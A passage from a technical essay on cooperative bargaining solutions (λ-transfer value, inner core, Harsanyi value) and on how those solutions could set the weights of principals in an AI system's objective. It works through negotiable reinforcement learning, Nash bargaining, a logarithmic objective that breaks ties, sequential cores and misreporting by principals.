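In a third of the joining orders trader 3 comes first and adds ε. In another third trader 3 comes second and adds (1 + ε)/2, because the earlier trader had a good that was useless alone. In the rest trader 3 comes last and adds 1 − (1 − ε) = ε. The average is

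⅓·[ε + (1 + ε)/2 + ε] = 1/6 + 5ε/6.

The other two traders are in symmetric positions and split the remainder equally, so each gets 5/12·(1 − ε). The group can reach these payoffs by giving each trader an amount of each good equal to their payoff. As ε goes to 0, the λ-transfer value tends to (5/12, 5/12, 1/6).

A trader who owns almost nothing therefore gets a sixth of the total, although traders 1 and 2 could leave and get almost ½ each. The sixth comes entirely from the orders in which trader 3 arrives second. Suppose trader 3 joins trader 1 when ε is 0. Trader 1 can give trader 3 a utility of ½ by handing over the whole unit of the first good, but trader 3 has nothing to give in return, so the pair can reach only (0, ½). The λ-weighted game nevertheless treats the ½ as shareable, so it credits trader 3 with a gain even though trader 1 could get none of it.

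The core rules out such a reward. Traders 1 and 2 can secure 1 − ε between them, and trader 3 can secure ε. These amounts add up to 1, so trader 3 gets exactly ε in every core outcome.

### The replies

John Harsanyi replied in the same issue with *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"* (1980), where he argued that cooperative solution concepts in general run into difficulties like these. He thought the best remedy was to model the bargaining itself as a noncooperative game, which specifies who can make which offers and when.

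Robert Aumann defended the λ-transfer value. Roth (1981) was already responding to him in *Some further thoughts on the NTU value and related matters*. Aumann's main reply, *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985), came later and explained the outcome by the players' fear of being left out. In Game A, player 1 can get 6 only if player 2 also turns player 3 down. If player 2 signs with player 3 first, player 1 gets nothing. So if the chance of losing player 2 is more than one half, player 1 does better to accept 3 from player 3 than to wait for player 2.

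A small model of the kind Harsanyi recommended shows when this fear is reasonable. Chance picks one of the three pairs. If both members agree, they carry out their plan and the game ends. Otherwise chance picks again, and delay does not reduce anyone's payoff.

Suppose players 1 and 2 both refuse player 3 every time. They will meet sooner or later and get 6 each, so neither has a reason to accept player 3's offer of c, which is less than 6. Now suppose both accept player 3. If player 1 refuses this time, the next draw is equally likely to bring 6 from player 2, c from player 3, or nothing, which averages (6 + c)/3. Accepting c is at least as good only if c is 3 or more. The fear can therefore be self-fulfilling when c is at least 3, and in Game A it is exactly 3.

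The model does not fully support Aumann's argument, however. When everyone accepts, each pair is equally likely to form, and the expected payoffs in Game A are (3, 3, 6). They approach (4, 4, 4) only as c approaches 6. Players 1 and 2 would also both prefer the equilibrium in which they refuse player 3, and a short conversation should be enough for them to agree on it. For c below 3, the fear makes no sense in this model, but the λ-transfer value is still (4, 4, 4).

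Roth (1986) answered Aumann's defence in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Aumann (1986) published a rejoinder under the same title on the following pages. Hart wrote in his 1990 survey that the truth, if there is one, lies somewhere in between.

Harsanyi's rule is an alternative. Hart preferred its results in Roth's examples, and also applied it to Shafer's, reporting that the difficulties "disappear". In Shafer's economy, equal dividends stop trader 3 from profiting much from impossible payments. Trader 1 needs both goods and can get only ε of the second one from trader 3, so trader 1 cannot gain more than ε in that pair, and the pair's dividend is at most ε each. For ε below 1/5, the dividends of all the smaller coalitions add up to 1 + 4ε. The full group has only 1 unit, so each trader gives back 4ε/3, and trader 3 is left with 3ε − 4ε/3 = 5ε/3.

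| Rule, with ε = 0.06 | Traders 1 and 2 get | Trader 3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| λ-transfer value | 0.39 each | 0.22 |
| Harsanyi value | 0.45 each | 0.10 |
| Competitive prices | 0.47 each | 0.06 |

Trader 3's Harsanyi payoff goes to zero along with the endowment, as one would expect. It is still slightly more than the core allows, so traders 1 and 2 could gain a little by leaving. In Game A the problem shrinks but remains, because under (5, 5, 2) players 1 and 2 each give up 1 unit for no benefit. Hart's claim is therefore more convincing for Shafer's economy than for Roth's game.

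### Predicting a bargain and recommending one

The payoffs (4, 4, 4) and (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) are hard to defend as predictions of what free bargainers would do, because in both cases two players can get more by dealing only with each other, without money or a lottery. Roth's and Shafer's objections succeed here unless something prevents those two from making their deal first.

Some bargaining procedures prevent this. In the protocol of *Forming coalitions and the Shapley NTU value* (2007), a single coalition grows by adding players in a random order. If the full group can make weighted transfers, the payoffs that players expect before the start are the λ-transfer value. The rule could therefore describe real bargaining, but only where a procedure of this sort binds the players, and players 1 and 2 in Game A would want to talk before the order was drawn.

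An arbitrator's recommendation has to meet a different standard. Aumann sees the value as this kind of compromise and contrasts it with outcomes that are themselves stable, such as those in the core. He deliberately avoids the word "fair" because of its ethical connotations. On this view, the fact that players 1 and 2 could do better by leaving is not an objection, because people often ask for arbitration to keep the strongest coalition from taking whatever it can.

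But an arbitrator also needs to give player 1 a reason to accept 4 instead of 6. In the λ-weighted game, the reason is that player 3 can create 12 units with either partner. Player 1 can answer that at most 3 of those units would reach a partner, and that the recommendation would be the same if none did. This is a good answer because a measure of what people contribute to each other should depend on what they can actually give each other.

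Trader 3 in Shafer's economy gets a sixth under the λ-transfer value because trader 3 can enjoy a single good, not because trader 3 is poor. If trader 3 were just as poor but needed the goods in equal amounts, as the others do, trader 3 would add ε in every position and get only ε. An arbitrator therefore can't justify the sixth as help for a poor trader either.

Arbitrators are also expected to treat identical people identically, which the λ-transfer value may fail to do. Shafer had noticed that a copy of one trader could enter with a weight of zero and get nothing, while the original kept a positive payoff. He left open whether this could happen when all the weights are positive. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, constructed an economy in which it does, and Aumann (1987), in *Value, Symmetry, and Equal Treatment*, published a comment on their result.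 A rule with several answers can be symmetric as a whole even if each answer treats identical players differently. In the earlier game with values (5, 3, 7) and (3, 5, 7), swapping the names of players 1 and 2 turns one answer into the other. But an arbitrator can carry out only one of the two, so one of these players still gets 5 and the other gets 3.

### When one set of weights passes both tests

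The conflict disappears in games where players add at least as much to large coalitions as to small ones. The λ-weighted game v_λ has this property, called *convexity*, if v_λ(S) + v_λ(T) ≤ v_λ(S ∪ T) + v_λ(S ∩ T) for all coalitions S and T, counting an empty intersection as 0. If v_λ is convex at the weights of a λ-transfer value x, then x is in the inner core with the same weights. The cardinal-convex games of *The Shapley transfer value without zero weights* meet this condition because their v_λ is convex at every set of weights.

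To prove this, take any coalition S and any order of joining. Let i be a member of S, and let P be the set of players who come before i. Convexity implies that i adds at least as much to P as to the members of S within P:

v_λ(P ∪ {i}) − v_λ(P) ≥ v_λ((P ∩ S) ∪ {i}) − v_λ(P ∩ S).

The left side is what i adds in this order. When we add these inequalities for all members of S, each term on the right cancels against the next until only v_λ(S) remains. The members of S therefore add at least v_λ(S) in total in every order, and so on average. Their average contributions are their Shapley payoffs, which equal λ_i·x_i because x is a λ-transfer value. Hence Σ λ_i·x_i ≥ v_λ(S) for every S, which is the inner core's condition.

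Game A fails this test, but Game B passes it at equal weights because every coalition containing both players 1 and 2 is worth 100 and the others are worth nothing.

A game can have a λ-transfer value in the inner core without being cardinal-convex. Suppose each pair that includes player 1 can produce 3 units, all of which go to player 1. Players 2 and 3 can get 1.5 units each as a pair, and the full group can share 12 units as long as player 1 gets no more than 4.5. The game is not cardinal-convex because the two pairs that include player 1 can together produce 6 units for player 1, which the full group cannot match. But at equal weights, every pair is worth 3 and the full group is worth 12, so the λ-transfer value is (4, 4, 4), which is in the inner core.

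Even convexity at the right weights is not necessary. Suppose there are three players, each worth 0 alone, with every pair worth 10 and the full group worth 18. Then v_λ is not convex, because two overlapping pairs total 20, which is more than 18. Yet the Shapley value gives each player 6, so every pair gets 12 and has no reason to leave for 10. In practice it is better to check directly that each coalition's weighted payoffs add up to at least v_λ(S).

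### Large markets

The rules also agree in large markets, even when v_λ isn't convex in the sense above. Aumann proved in 1975 that in an exchange economy with a continuum of traders and enough smoothness, the λ-transfer values are exactly the competitive outcomes, which are also the core outcomes. Hart (1994) explains why in *Value Equivalence Theorems*. When many small players join in random order, the group that has already arrived is almost always close to a scaled-down copy of the whole market. A player of a given type therefore adds nearly the same amount at every stage, equal to the rate at which v_λ grows as players of that type are added.

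For example, suppose that a mass s of workers and a mass t of plots of land produce √(s·t) units, and that the market has a mass of 1 of workers and 4 of plots. Total output is 2. At that ratio, extra workers add output at a rate of ½·√(4/1) = 1 and extra plots at a rate of ½·√(1/4) = ¼. These rates are the same in a market half the size with the same ratio. Under the Shapley value, workers therefore get 1 and plots get ¼ per unit of mass, for a total of 1 + 4·¼ = 2. A coalition with s workers and t plots gets s + t/4, which is at least the √(s·t) it could produce alone because (√s − ½√t)² cannot be negative, so no coalition can gain by leaving.

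Hart reports that without smoothness every value is still in the core, but some core outcomes may not be values. Shafer's economy isn't smooth, because traders 1 and 2 get nothing from an extra unit of one good alone, but its paradox still fades as the market grows. Suppose there are 100 traders of each kind and the third kind owns nothing. A single trader of the third kind can use all the unmatched goods, so only the first of them to arrive adds anything, and that trader adds half the unmatched amount at that moment. Few others have arrived by then, so this contribution averages less than half a unit. Divided among the 100 traders of the third kind, it is less than 0.005 each, while every other trader gets almost ½.

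The agreement extends beyond markets. Hart's survey describes a result by Wooders and Zame for games in which no player adds more than a fixed amount to any coalition and separate coalitions lose nothing by merging. If each player has enough close substitutes, a coalition can gain only a very small amount per member by leaving the Shapley outcome. Wooders and Zame then extended the result to the λ-transfer value. An agent that serves thousands of similar individuals may therefore face little conflict between the rules, but the result gives no such assurance for an agent that serves three ministries.

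Harsanyi's rule, which did better in the small examples, does worse in large markets. In *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies* (1996), Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a smooth economy whose only competitive equilibrium is not among its Harsanyi values, and this remains true after small changes to the economy. The Harsanyi value of a large market is in the core if the potential, from which the dividends can be computed, varies smoothly near the full group, but this condition often fails when utility is not transferable.

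### Stable outcomes as weighted values

When the rules disagree in a TU game, one can always keep a stable outcome and justify it as a Shapley value with unequal shares. A *weighted* Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend in proportion to fixed bargaining weights instead of equally, and Monderer and colleagues proved in 1992 that every core outcome is a weighted Shapley value for some such weights.

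Yokote (2017) asked whether this remains true when utility is not transferable. It does not for Shapley's rule, because the weighted λ-transfer values can miss part of the core. However, every core outcome is either an egalitarian solution of Kalai and Samet for some positive weights or a limit of such solutions. These solutions use comparison weights that the players have fixed in advance. Yokote concludes that, judged by its relation to the core, the egalitarian solution is the better extension of the weighted Shapley value.

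Game A shows why the limits are needed. In an egalitarian solution, a larger weight gives a player a smaller payoff, because each player's payoff is multiplied by their weight before dividends are equalised. Raising player 3's weight from 2 to 10, while the others' weights stay at 1, moves the outcome from (5.4, 5.4, 1.2) to (5.86, 5.86, 0.29). Still higher weights bring it closer to (6, 6, 0) without reaching it. An agent that maximised the weighted sum at (1, 1, 10) would instead pick one of player 3's plans.

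Yokote's result also does not independently support a core outcome. If the principals choose the outcome first and then look for bargaining weights that produce it, the weights describe their choice but do not justify it.

### Choosing between the rules

Principals can find out whether they face a conflict before arguing about which rule is right:

1. Compute the λ-transfer value x and its weights λ. If there are several, test each of them.
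2. For every coalition S, compare the weighted payoffs of its members with v_λ(S). If no coalition falls short, use x and λ.
3. If some coalition falls short and x is at a corner of the frontier, look for other supporting weights with the linear programme from the inner-core test.
4. If no weights pass, find out whether any coalition could really make all its members better off, or whether its gain depends on transfers it cannot make.
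5. If the gain is real, choose between fairness and stability, and record who loses by the choice.

Step 2 takes little extra computation, because computing x already requires every v_λ(S). Step 3 matters because an outcome can be stable with weights other than the ones that make it equitable. Suppose three players can together choose a plan that pays (4, 4, 4). Player 1 can also get 9 with either partner's help, player 2 can get 9 with player 3's help, and the helpers get nothing. At equal weights each pair is worth 9 and the full group 12, so (4, 4, 4) is the λ-transfer value. It is not stable at those weights, because each pair receives only 8. At weights (16, 20, 25), however, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} receive 144, 164 and 180 and can produce only 144, 144 and 180 on their own, so the outcome is stable. But the agent would then value player 3's interests more than 1.5 times as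 much as player 1's, which Shapley's condition does not support. The principals can therefore agree on the outcome here and still have to choose the weights.

The procedure gives these results for the main examples:

| Game | λ-transfer value | Coalition that falls short | Can it really do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game B | (50, 50, 0) | None | – |
| Inoue's game | (1, 3/8, 5/8) | Players 1 and 2, and players 1 and 3 | Not for player 1, who cannot gain |
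| Game A | (4, 4, 4) | Players 1 and 2 | Yes, with (6, 6) |
| Shafer's economy, ε = 0 | (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) | Traders 1 and 2 | Yes, with (½, ½) |

If the gain is only theoretical, the value is in the ordinary core, and principals who cannot pay each other or set up randomised blocking plans can reasonably keep it. If the gain is real, the choice of rule depends mostly on whether the coalition is free to leave. A recommendation of (4, 4, 4) is useless if players 1 and 2 can ignore it, so stability should then come first, and the principals should say openly that player 3 gets nothing because of a weak bargaining position. In Shafer's economy with ε = 0, the stable outcome (½, ½, 0) has the same equal weights as the λ-transfer value, so no one could tell from the weights alone which rule the principals had chosen.

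If the principals are committed to staying together, they can reasonably choose weights by fairness, though the Harsanyi value is then worth considering too, since it reflects what player 3 can offer. A contract can create this commitment. Suppose everyone who leaves in Game A loses 2 units of utility. Each pair is then worth 8 instead of 12 at equal weights, the λ-transfer value is still (4, 4, 4), and every pair already has the 8 it could get by leaving. The same outcome and weights now satisfy both rules. But players 1 and 2 would have to accept this penalty while they could still leave and get 6 each. They are likely to agree only if they sign before they know which of the three positions they will occupy, or if someone with authority over them requires it.

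## Putting the weights into an AI's objective

AI researchers have studied agents with several principals since at least 2017, but they have mostly not asked where the weights should come from. Critch considers two nations, or a couple buying a domestic robot, who can share one machine or get one each. His theorem describes the efficient policies for a shared machine, and he leaves its starting weights for the players to bargain over. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove the same result for principals such as companies and states. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way.

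### Negotiable reinforcement learning

The agent starts with a weight w_i for each principal. As it observes the world, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to those observations:

current weight of i = w_i · P_i(observations so far, given the agent's actions).

It also uses each principal's own beliefs to predict how much utility that principal will get from an action.

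For example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. With fixed equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and each of them gets 20. If the robot instead starts with equal weights and updates them when it sees the colour, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9·30 = 27, against 0.9·20 + 0.1·20 = 20 for halving it, so she gets all of it. Similarly, Bob gets all of a green cake. Before seeing the colour, each believes they have a 90% chance of getting the whole cake, so each expects a utility of 27. Critch proves that any fixed weights would leave at least one of them worse off.

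Desai and colleagues' agent moves through a grid with two goals. Principal 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes that its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wants it to reach the other and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. When moves never failed, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal. Each successful move raised principal 1's relative weight by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves, the weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards principal 1's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and principal 1's weight immediately dropped to zero.

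Any starting weights give an efficient policy, even if Alice gets all the weight. Critch lists the players' fallbacks first among the things his theory leaves out, and the λ-transfer value and the inner core could take them into account. Both can use each principal's expected utility, under that principal's own beliefs, as the payoff x_i, and the set of achievable payoffs is still convex. If Alice and Bob both have fallbacks of 0, the payoffs (27, 27) have the largest possible total and split it equally, so equal starting weights meet the conditions for both the λ-transfer value and the inner core.

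### How recent work sets weights

Researchers who do derive weights for several users or objectives often use the Nash bargaining solution. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a method for training a language model on several rewards, with new weights computed at every step. The method looks for weights that make each reward's weight times its gain from the step equal across rewards. The λ-transfer value also equalizes weighted gains if only the full group can gain from cooperation, because the Shapley value then splits the total weighted gain equally. However, the training method applies this condition to each step, while Shapley's rule applies it to the final outcome.

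A Nash solution also needs fallbacks. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers have to specify one for each agent but usually leave it implicit. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) computes the fallbacks instead. The objectives first compete until they reach an equilibrium, and each objective's loss at that equilibrium becomes its fallback. Training then maximises the product of the improvements over these fallbacks.

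With two principals and fixed fallbacks, the Nash solution is the λ-transfer value. With three or more, the Nash solution doesn't depend on what pairs of principals can do together. In Game B it gives the banker a third of the 100 units, whereas the λ-transfer value gives the banker nothing. In Game A it selects (4, 4, 4), although the only efficient point in the core is (6, 6, 0). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also shows that the Nash solution can lie outside the core even when the core is nonempty.

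Other researchers do consider coalitions, but measure their power by head count. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, want a language model to write a statement for a group with different opinions. Their method picks a lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of the members' expected utilities. This lottery is in a core where a coalition S with |S| of the n members controls only a share |S|/n of the probability. In their test on a small tree of 81 statements, coalitions could block the policy with the largest sum of utilities, but not the one with the largest product. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) proves that each member gets the same utility from every lottery with the largest product, and that this utility is above zero.

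This kind of core can reverse the verdict of the one based on V(S), as Game A shows:

| Outcome in Game A | If coalitions can carry out their own plans | If coalitions control a share of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | Players 1 and 2 leave and get 6 each | Stable, since two-thirds of (6, 6) is only (4, 4) |
| (6, 6, 0) | Stable | Player 3 objects, since a third of 9 is 3 |

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) bases a coalition's veto power on its share of the members. For example, a coalition of 60% of the members can reject an option if they all prefer the same 40% of the alternatives to it. Neither approach takes into account what the members could do without the agent.

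AI training also uses the Shapley value, but to assign credit. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses it to reward each of several candidate answers for its contribution to the set, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to value sources of training data. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) models preference dimensions as players in a cooperative game. Its method accepts a training step that harms one dimension if the "dominant coalition" gains enough. However, such a coalition cannot leave and train its own model.

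No published work appears to have used the λ-transfer value or the inner core to set the utility weights in an AI system's objective. The closest work in computer science is probably by Greco and colleagues, who define the λ-transfer value for games written as mixed-integer constraints but don't use it as an agent's objective. What follows therefore mostly applies the theory, and nobody has tested it on a deployed system.

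### Ties, and a repair

At the equal weights that match (4, 4, 4) in Game A, all three plans tie, so an agent has no reason to choose the lottery that yields (4, 4, 4). A tiny error in player 3's weight would decide whether the agent chooses the first plan.

Critch noticed this problem with flat frontiers and suggested changing the players' utilities slightly so that the frontier curves. One can also leave the utilities alone and curve the objective. If x is the agreed outcome and d lists the fallbacks, the agent can choose the expected utilities u that maximise

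Σ λ_i·(x_i − d_i)·log(u_i − d_i).

In Game A, the weights are 1, the fallbacks are 0 and each x_i is 4, so the objective is 4·(log u_1 + log u_2 + log u_3). Every lottery over the plans gives payoffs that add up to 12. The sum of the logarithms is largest when the three payoffs are equal, so the agent now chooses (4, 4, 4):

| Outcome | Weighted sum | Logarithmic objective |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 16.6 |
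| (3, 3, 6) | 12 | 16.0 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 12 | 15.6 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 12 | −∞ |

The repair works for any efficient x that gives everyone more than their fallback, provided that λ supports x. At u = x, the objective rises with u_i at the rate λ_i·(x_i − d_i)/(x_i − d_i) = λ_i, the same rate as the weighted sum. Because logarithms curve downwards, moving from x to any other u changes the objective by less than Σ λ_i·(u_i − x_i). That sum cannot be positive, because x has the largest weighted sum, so every other outcome scores lower than x. If x_i equals d_i for some player, that player's term vanishes, and the agent needs a separate instruction not to let anyone fall below their fallback.

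If the fallbacks are 0 and x is a λ-transfer value, the coefficients λ_i·x_i are the Shapley payoffs in v_λ. They act as bargaining weights, so they can distinguish outcomes with the same comparison weights. For the Harsanyi value of Game A, for example, the coefficients are 5, 5 and 2, and the agent chooses (5, 5, 2). Small errors in the coefficients now have small effects, so raising player 3's coefficient by 1% changes (4, 4, 4) to about (3.99, 3.99, 4.03).

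The agent has to take the logarithm of each principal's *expected* utility and choose the whole lottery at once. If it averaged the logarithms of the actual payoffs, every plan in Game A would score −∞, because each leaves someone with nothing. It also mustn't reconsider after the draw, because the same objective would then favour drawing again. For text, Blair and Larson show how to carry out a chosen lottery one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The model picks each token with the probability the lottery gives to statements that continue that way.

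Measuring the fallbacks may be harder. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only a weighted sum of rewards, up to an added constant, leads to the same best policy for every reward function consistent with the preference data. The logarithm depends on how far an answer is above the fallback, but comparisons between two answers show only how far apart they are. Developers who use this repair should therefore also ask people to compare the agent's answers with what they would get without the agent.

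### Agreements that have to last

An outcome can pass both tests when the principals sign and fail them later. Suppose two principals share an agent that weights them equally, and a coin toss will decide which of them gets 10 from its next task and which gets nothing. Either principal could leave and get 3. Before the toss, each expects 5. The total of 10 is the largest possible, and each gets their fallback plus half the gain of 4, so (5, 5) is both a λ-transfer value and in the inner core. After the toss, the loser expects 0 and would rather leave with 3.

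If the principals cannot bind themselves or pay each other, they will foresee this and get only 3 each. A binding agreement is therefore worth 2 to each. If they can make payments, the winner can give the loser 3, leaving them with 7 and 3. Each still expects 5 before the toss, and neither wants to leave afterwards.

Economists have developed versions of the core for this problem. Herings, Predtetchinski and Perea, in *The weak sequential core for two-period economies*, require an agreement to be stable both before and after the uncertainty is resolved. They count only credible deviations, meaning those that no smaller group within the deviating coalition would block. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) reports that when players can divide each coalition's total freely, such an agreement exists if the game is convex in every state of the world. The coin-toss game with payments meets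 this condition because the 10 units exceed the sum of the two fallbacks.

*The Strong Sequential Core for Two-period Economies* (Predtetchinski, Herings and Peters, 2002) sets a stricter test, in which the outcome must also be in the core of the economy that results from the contracts already carried out. If people can write a contract for every contingency, this test rules out nothing that the ordinary core allows. In almost all financial economies where they cannot, no outcome passes. Principals of an AI system are unlikely to foresee every contingency, so they shouldn't expect one set of weights to keep everyone satisfied at all times.

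Repeated tasks can give the loser of a toss a reason to stay. Suppose another task, with a new toss, follows each one with probability δ, and a principal who leaves gets 3 per task from then on. A loser who stays gives up 3 now but gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average on each later task. The expected number of later tasks is δ/(1 − δ), so staying is worthwhile if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 0.6.

Negotiable reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because a principal with wrong beliefs also loses weight. Desai and colleagues worried that losing principals would be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point along the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations to estimate what the loser still expected to get. The estimate for principal 2 stayed high until the agent turned towards the other goal, then fell sharply. Alice and Bob have the same problem with the cake, because whoever loses the bet goes from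 expecting 27 to getting nothing.

The coalitions' options can also change over time. In *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012), what a coalition can earn depends on earlier payouts, and a coalition that leaves starts a game of its own. An AI system could similarly teach one principal enough to manage without the system. Recomputing the weights whenever a fallback improved would give the principals a reason to spend effort on improving their fallbacks, but if the weights were never recomputed, someone might eventually leave. Reviewing the weights on a fixed schedule seems a reasonable compromise, though principals would still have an incentive to improve their fallbacks before each review.

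### Private information

Principals gain nothing by rescaling the utilities they report, but they can gain by misreporting the *shape* of a utility function. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two agents divide a pie. The first agent's utility equals its share, x, and the second's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution maximises x·√(1 − x), so the first agent gets two-thirds and the second gets a third. If the second agent pretended that its utility was linear too, it would get half.

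A principal can also gain by exaggerating its fallback. When two principals share 10 units, one that falsely claims a fallback of 4 instead of 0 gets 7 units under the λ-transfer value rather than 5. Each unit of exaggeration gains it half a unit, until the claimed fallbacks add up to more than the agent can deliver and the deal collapses. Critch warns that Alice could exaggerate her alternative in this way to get more weight from Bob. Principals can partly guard against this by asking for evidence, such as a written offer from another supplier, but it is hard to verify how strongly someone wants something. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) therefore treats alignment with conflicting preferences as partly a problem of designing rules under which strategic people report truthfully.

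Roger Myerson extended the theory of weights to this problem in 1984. A principal's private information is their *type*, and an agreement specifies what the agent does for every combination of reported types. No principal may gain by reporting a false type. These honesty conditions restrict what the agent can do, so Myerson replaced each principal's weighted utility with a *virtual utility* that takes this restriction into account.

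Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* describes a sale we can use to compute one. An object is of high quality with probability 2/5, and only the seller knows its quality. A high-quality object is worth $5 to the seller and $10 to the buyer, and a low-quality one is worth $0 and $5. Trade would always create $5 of value. Suppose the plan charges the buyer the object's full value to them, $10 or $5. A seller with a low-quality object would then claim that its quality is high, so the plan lets a sale at $10 go ahead only half the time. With that limit, lying brings the seller an expected $5, the same as telling the truth.

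Let λ_H and λ_L be the weights of the two types of seller, u_H and u_L their gains from a decision, and α the cost of the condition that stops the low type from lying. The seller's virtual utility is

- (λ_H·u_H − α·u_L) / (2/5) if quality is high, and
- (λ_L + α)·u_L / (3/5) if quality is low.

With a weight of 1 for the buyer, the plan is efficient at λ_H = 0.8, λ_L = 0.2 and α = 0.4. When a high-quality object sells at price p, u_H is p − 5 and u_L is p, so the seller's virtual utility is 2·(p − 5) − p = p − 10. The agent acts as if giving up the object cost the seller $10 instead of $5. The buyer's gain is 10 − p, so the two sum to zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between trading and not trading, and can refuse half of these sales. If quality is low, the virtual utilities sum to 5, and trade always goes ahead.

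Myerson extended the λ-transfer value by replacing weighted utilities with virtual ones. Salamanca found that this version, like Shapley's original rule in Game A, can give too much to a player whom the others don't need. In his example, players 1 and 2 can reach a fair, efficient agreement without player 3, who is better informed, yet Myerson's solution gives player 3 a considerable payoff. Salamanca's extension of the Harsanyi value gives player 3 less because it requires every smaller coalition's plan to be equitable too. But some games have no such solution, even with free disposal, which does guarantee one when everyone has the same information.

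His later solution, which extends the consistent value of Maschler and Owen, always exists if one accepts certain limiting cases. In all these versions, the agent needs to know how likely each type is. Developers might be able to estimate these probabilities for a system with a few institutional principals, but doing so would be much harder for a system with thousands of users.

### Real payments at other rates

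Both rules use imaginary transfers at rates set by the weights. If the principals can really pay each other at different rates, the weights may no longer be right. In the earlier example, two players with fallbacks of 0 and the frontier x_2 = 12 − x_1² have a λ-transfer value of (2, 8), with weights of 4 to 1. Suppose they can also pay each other money, and each unit paid lowers the giver's utility by one and raises the receiver's by one. They could then ask the agent for (1, 11) and have player 2 pay 1.5 units to player 1. This would give them (2.5, 9.5), which is better for both than (2, 8).

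If payments are possible from the start, the description of the game should include them. The frontier then becomes a straight line, the weights must be equal, and the λ-transfer value is (6.125, 6.125). Player 2 would prefer to hide the possibility of payments until the agent had settled on (2, 8), and then suggest them.

Payments can also make a stable outcome unstable. The inner core outcome of Game A, (6, 6, 0), is stable with weights (3, 3, 1) because player 3 can offer a partner only 3 units. Suppose player 3 could pay player 1 directly, and each unit player 3 gave up was worth k units to player 1. Player 1 could then get up to 3 + 9k by joining player 3, which is more than 6 if k is greater than 1/3. An imaginary transfer under weights of 3 and 1 has a rate of 1/3, so payments at any higher rate break the agreement, and at k = 1 the core is empty.

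Salamanca gives an example where the rate depends on the size of the payment. A seller has an object worth $0 to the seller and $10 to the buyer, and pays a 60% tax on income from it above $5. Each dollar from the buyer is worth a dollar to the seller up to $5 and 40 cents after that. The frontier has a corner at (5, 5), and any weights from (1, 1) to (2.5, 1) support it. A tax, a fee or a legal ban on payments can thus affect which weights are acceptable even if no payment takes place.

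### Too many coalitions

The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each added principal, and someone has to estimate what each coalition could achieve. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* offers a possible shortcut when there are few principals. It measures how each of nine data sources changes a base model's probabilities and adds up the changes for the sources in a combination, which avoids training a model for each of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations (including the empty one). Developers could use the same method to estimate what a coalition's own AI system would do, if the principals' effects on a model are additive.

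This doesn't work for hundreds of principals. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* notes that even determining whether a core is empty is NP-hard for most types of cooperative game. Sampling joining orders gives a good estimate of the Shapley value, but sampling coalitions gives only weak evidence of stability. If 3,000 random coalitions all pass the inner-core test, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all coalitions would fail. With 30 principals, more than a million coalitions could still do better by leaving, and any one of them could break the agreement.

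It seems better to test the coalitions most likely to form, such as principals in the same country or industry, or with existing contracts. Grouping similar users into one player also reduces the number of coalitions, but the choice of groups can change the shares.

### What "coalition-proof" means

An outcome is coalition-proof here if it passes the inner core's test at the agent's own weights. Suitable weights alone don't guarantee such an outcome, because several outcomes may tie at those weights and the agent may choose an unstable one. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the estimates of V(S) are, and some games have no coalition-proof outcome.

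*Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium*, a different idea that Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, applies to players who cannot sign binding agreements. When a coalition changes its members' actions while everyone else's stay the same, the change counts only if no smaller group within the coalition would then want to change its actions again.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Two players get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. Both players would gain by switching to cooperation, but this doesn't count as a valid deviation because each would then prefer to defect. In the inner core's sense, mutual cooperation is coalition-proof, because at equal weights (3, 3) has the largest total and gives each player more than the 1 they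 could secure alone. An AI system that both players trust to act for them could supply the commitment this requires. If either player can override the system, the Nash version is the more relevant test.

Neither version covers collusion, where principals coordinate false reports while staying in the agreement. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) studies rules that resist collusion, both with and without payments. A system may need such rules as well, because principals may benefit from coordinating false reports even when they have no reason to leave as a group.

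### Should outside power count?

The moral objection to both rules is that they give people more for having better alternatives. Suppose the two players with the frontier x_2 = 12 − x_1² start with fallbacks of 0, and then player 2 finds another supplier who offers 9. The λ-transfer value moves from (2, 8) to (1, 11), and player 1's relative weight falls from 4 to 2, even though player 1's needs have not changed. A poorer principal will often have fewer alternatives. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* holds that weighing people unequally requires strong justification.

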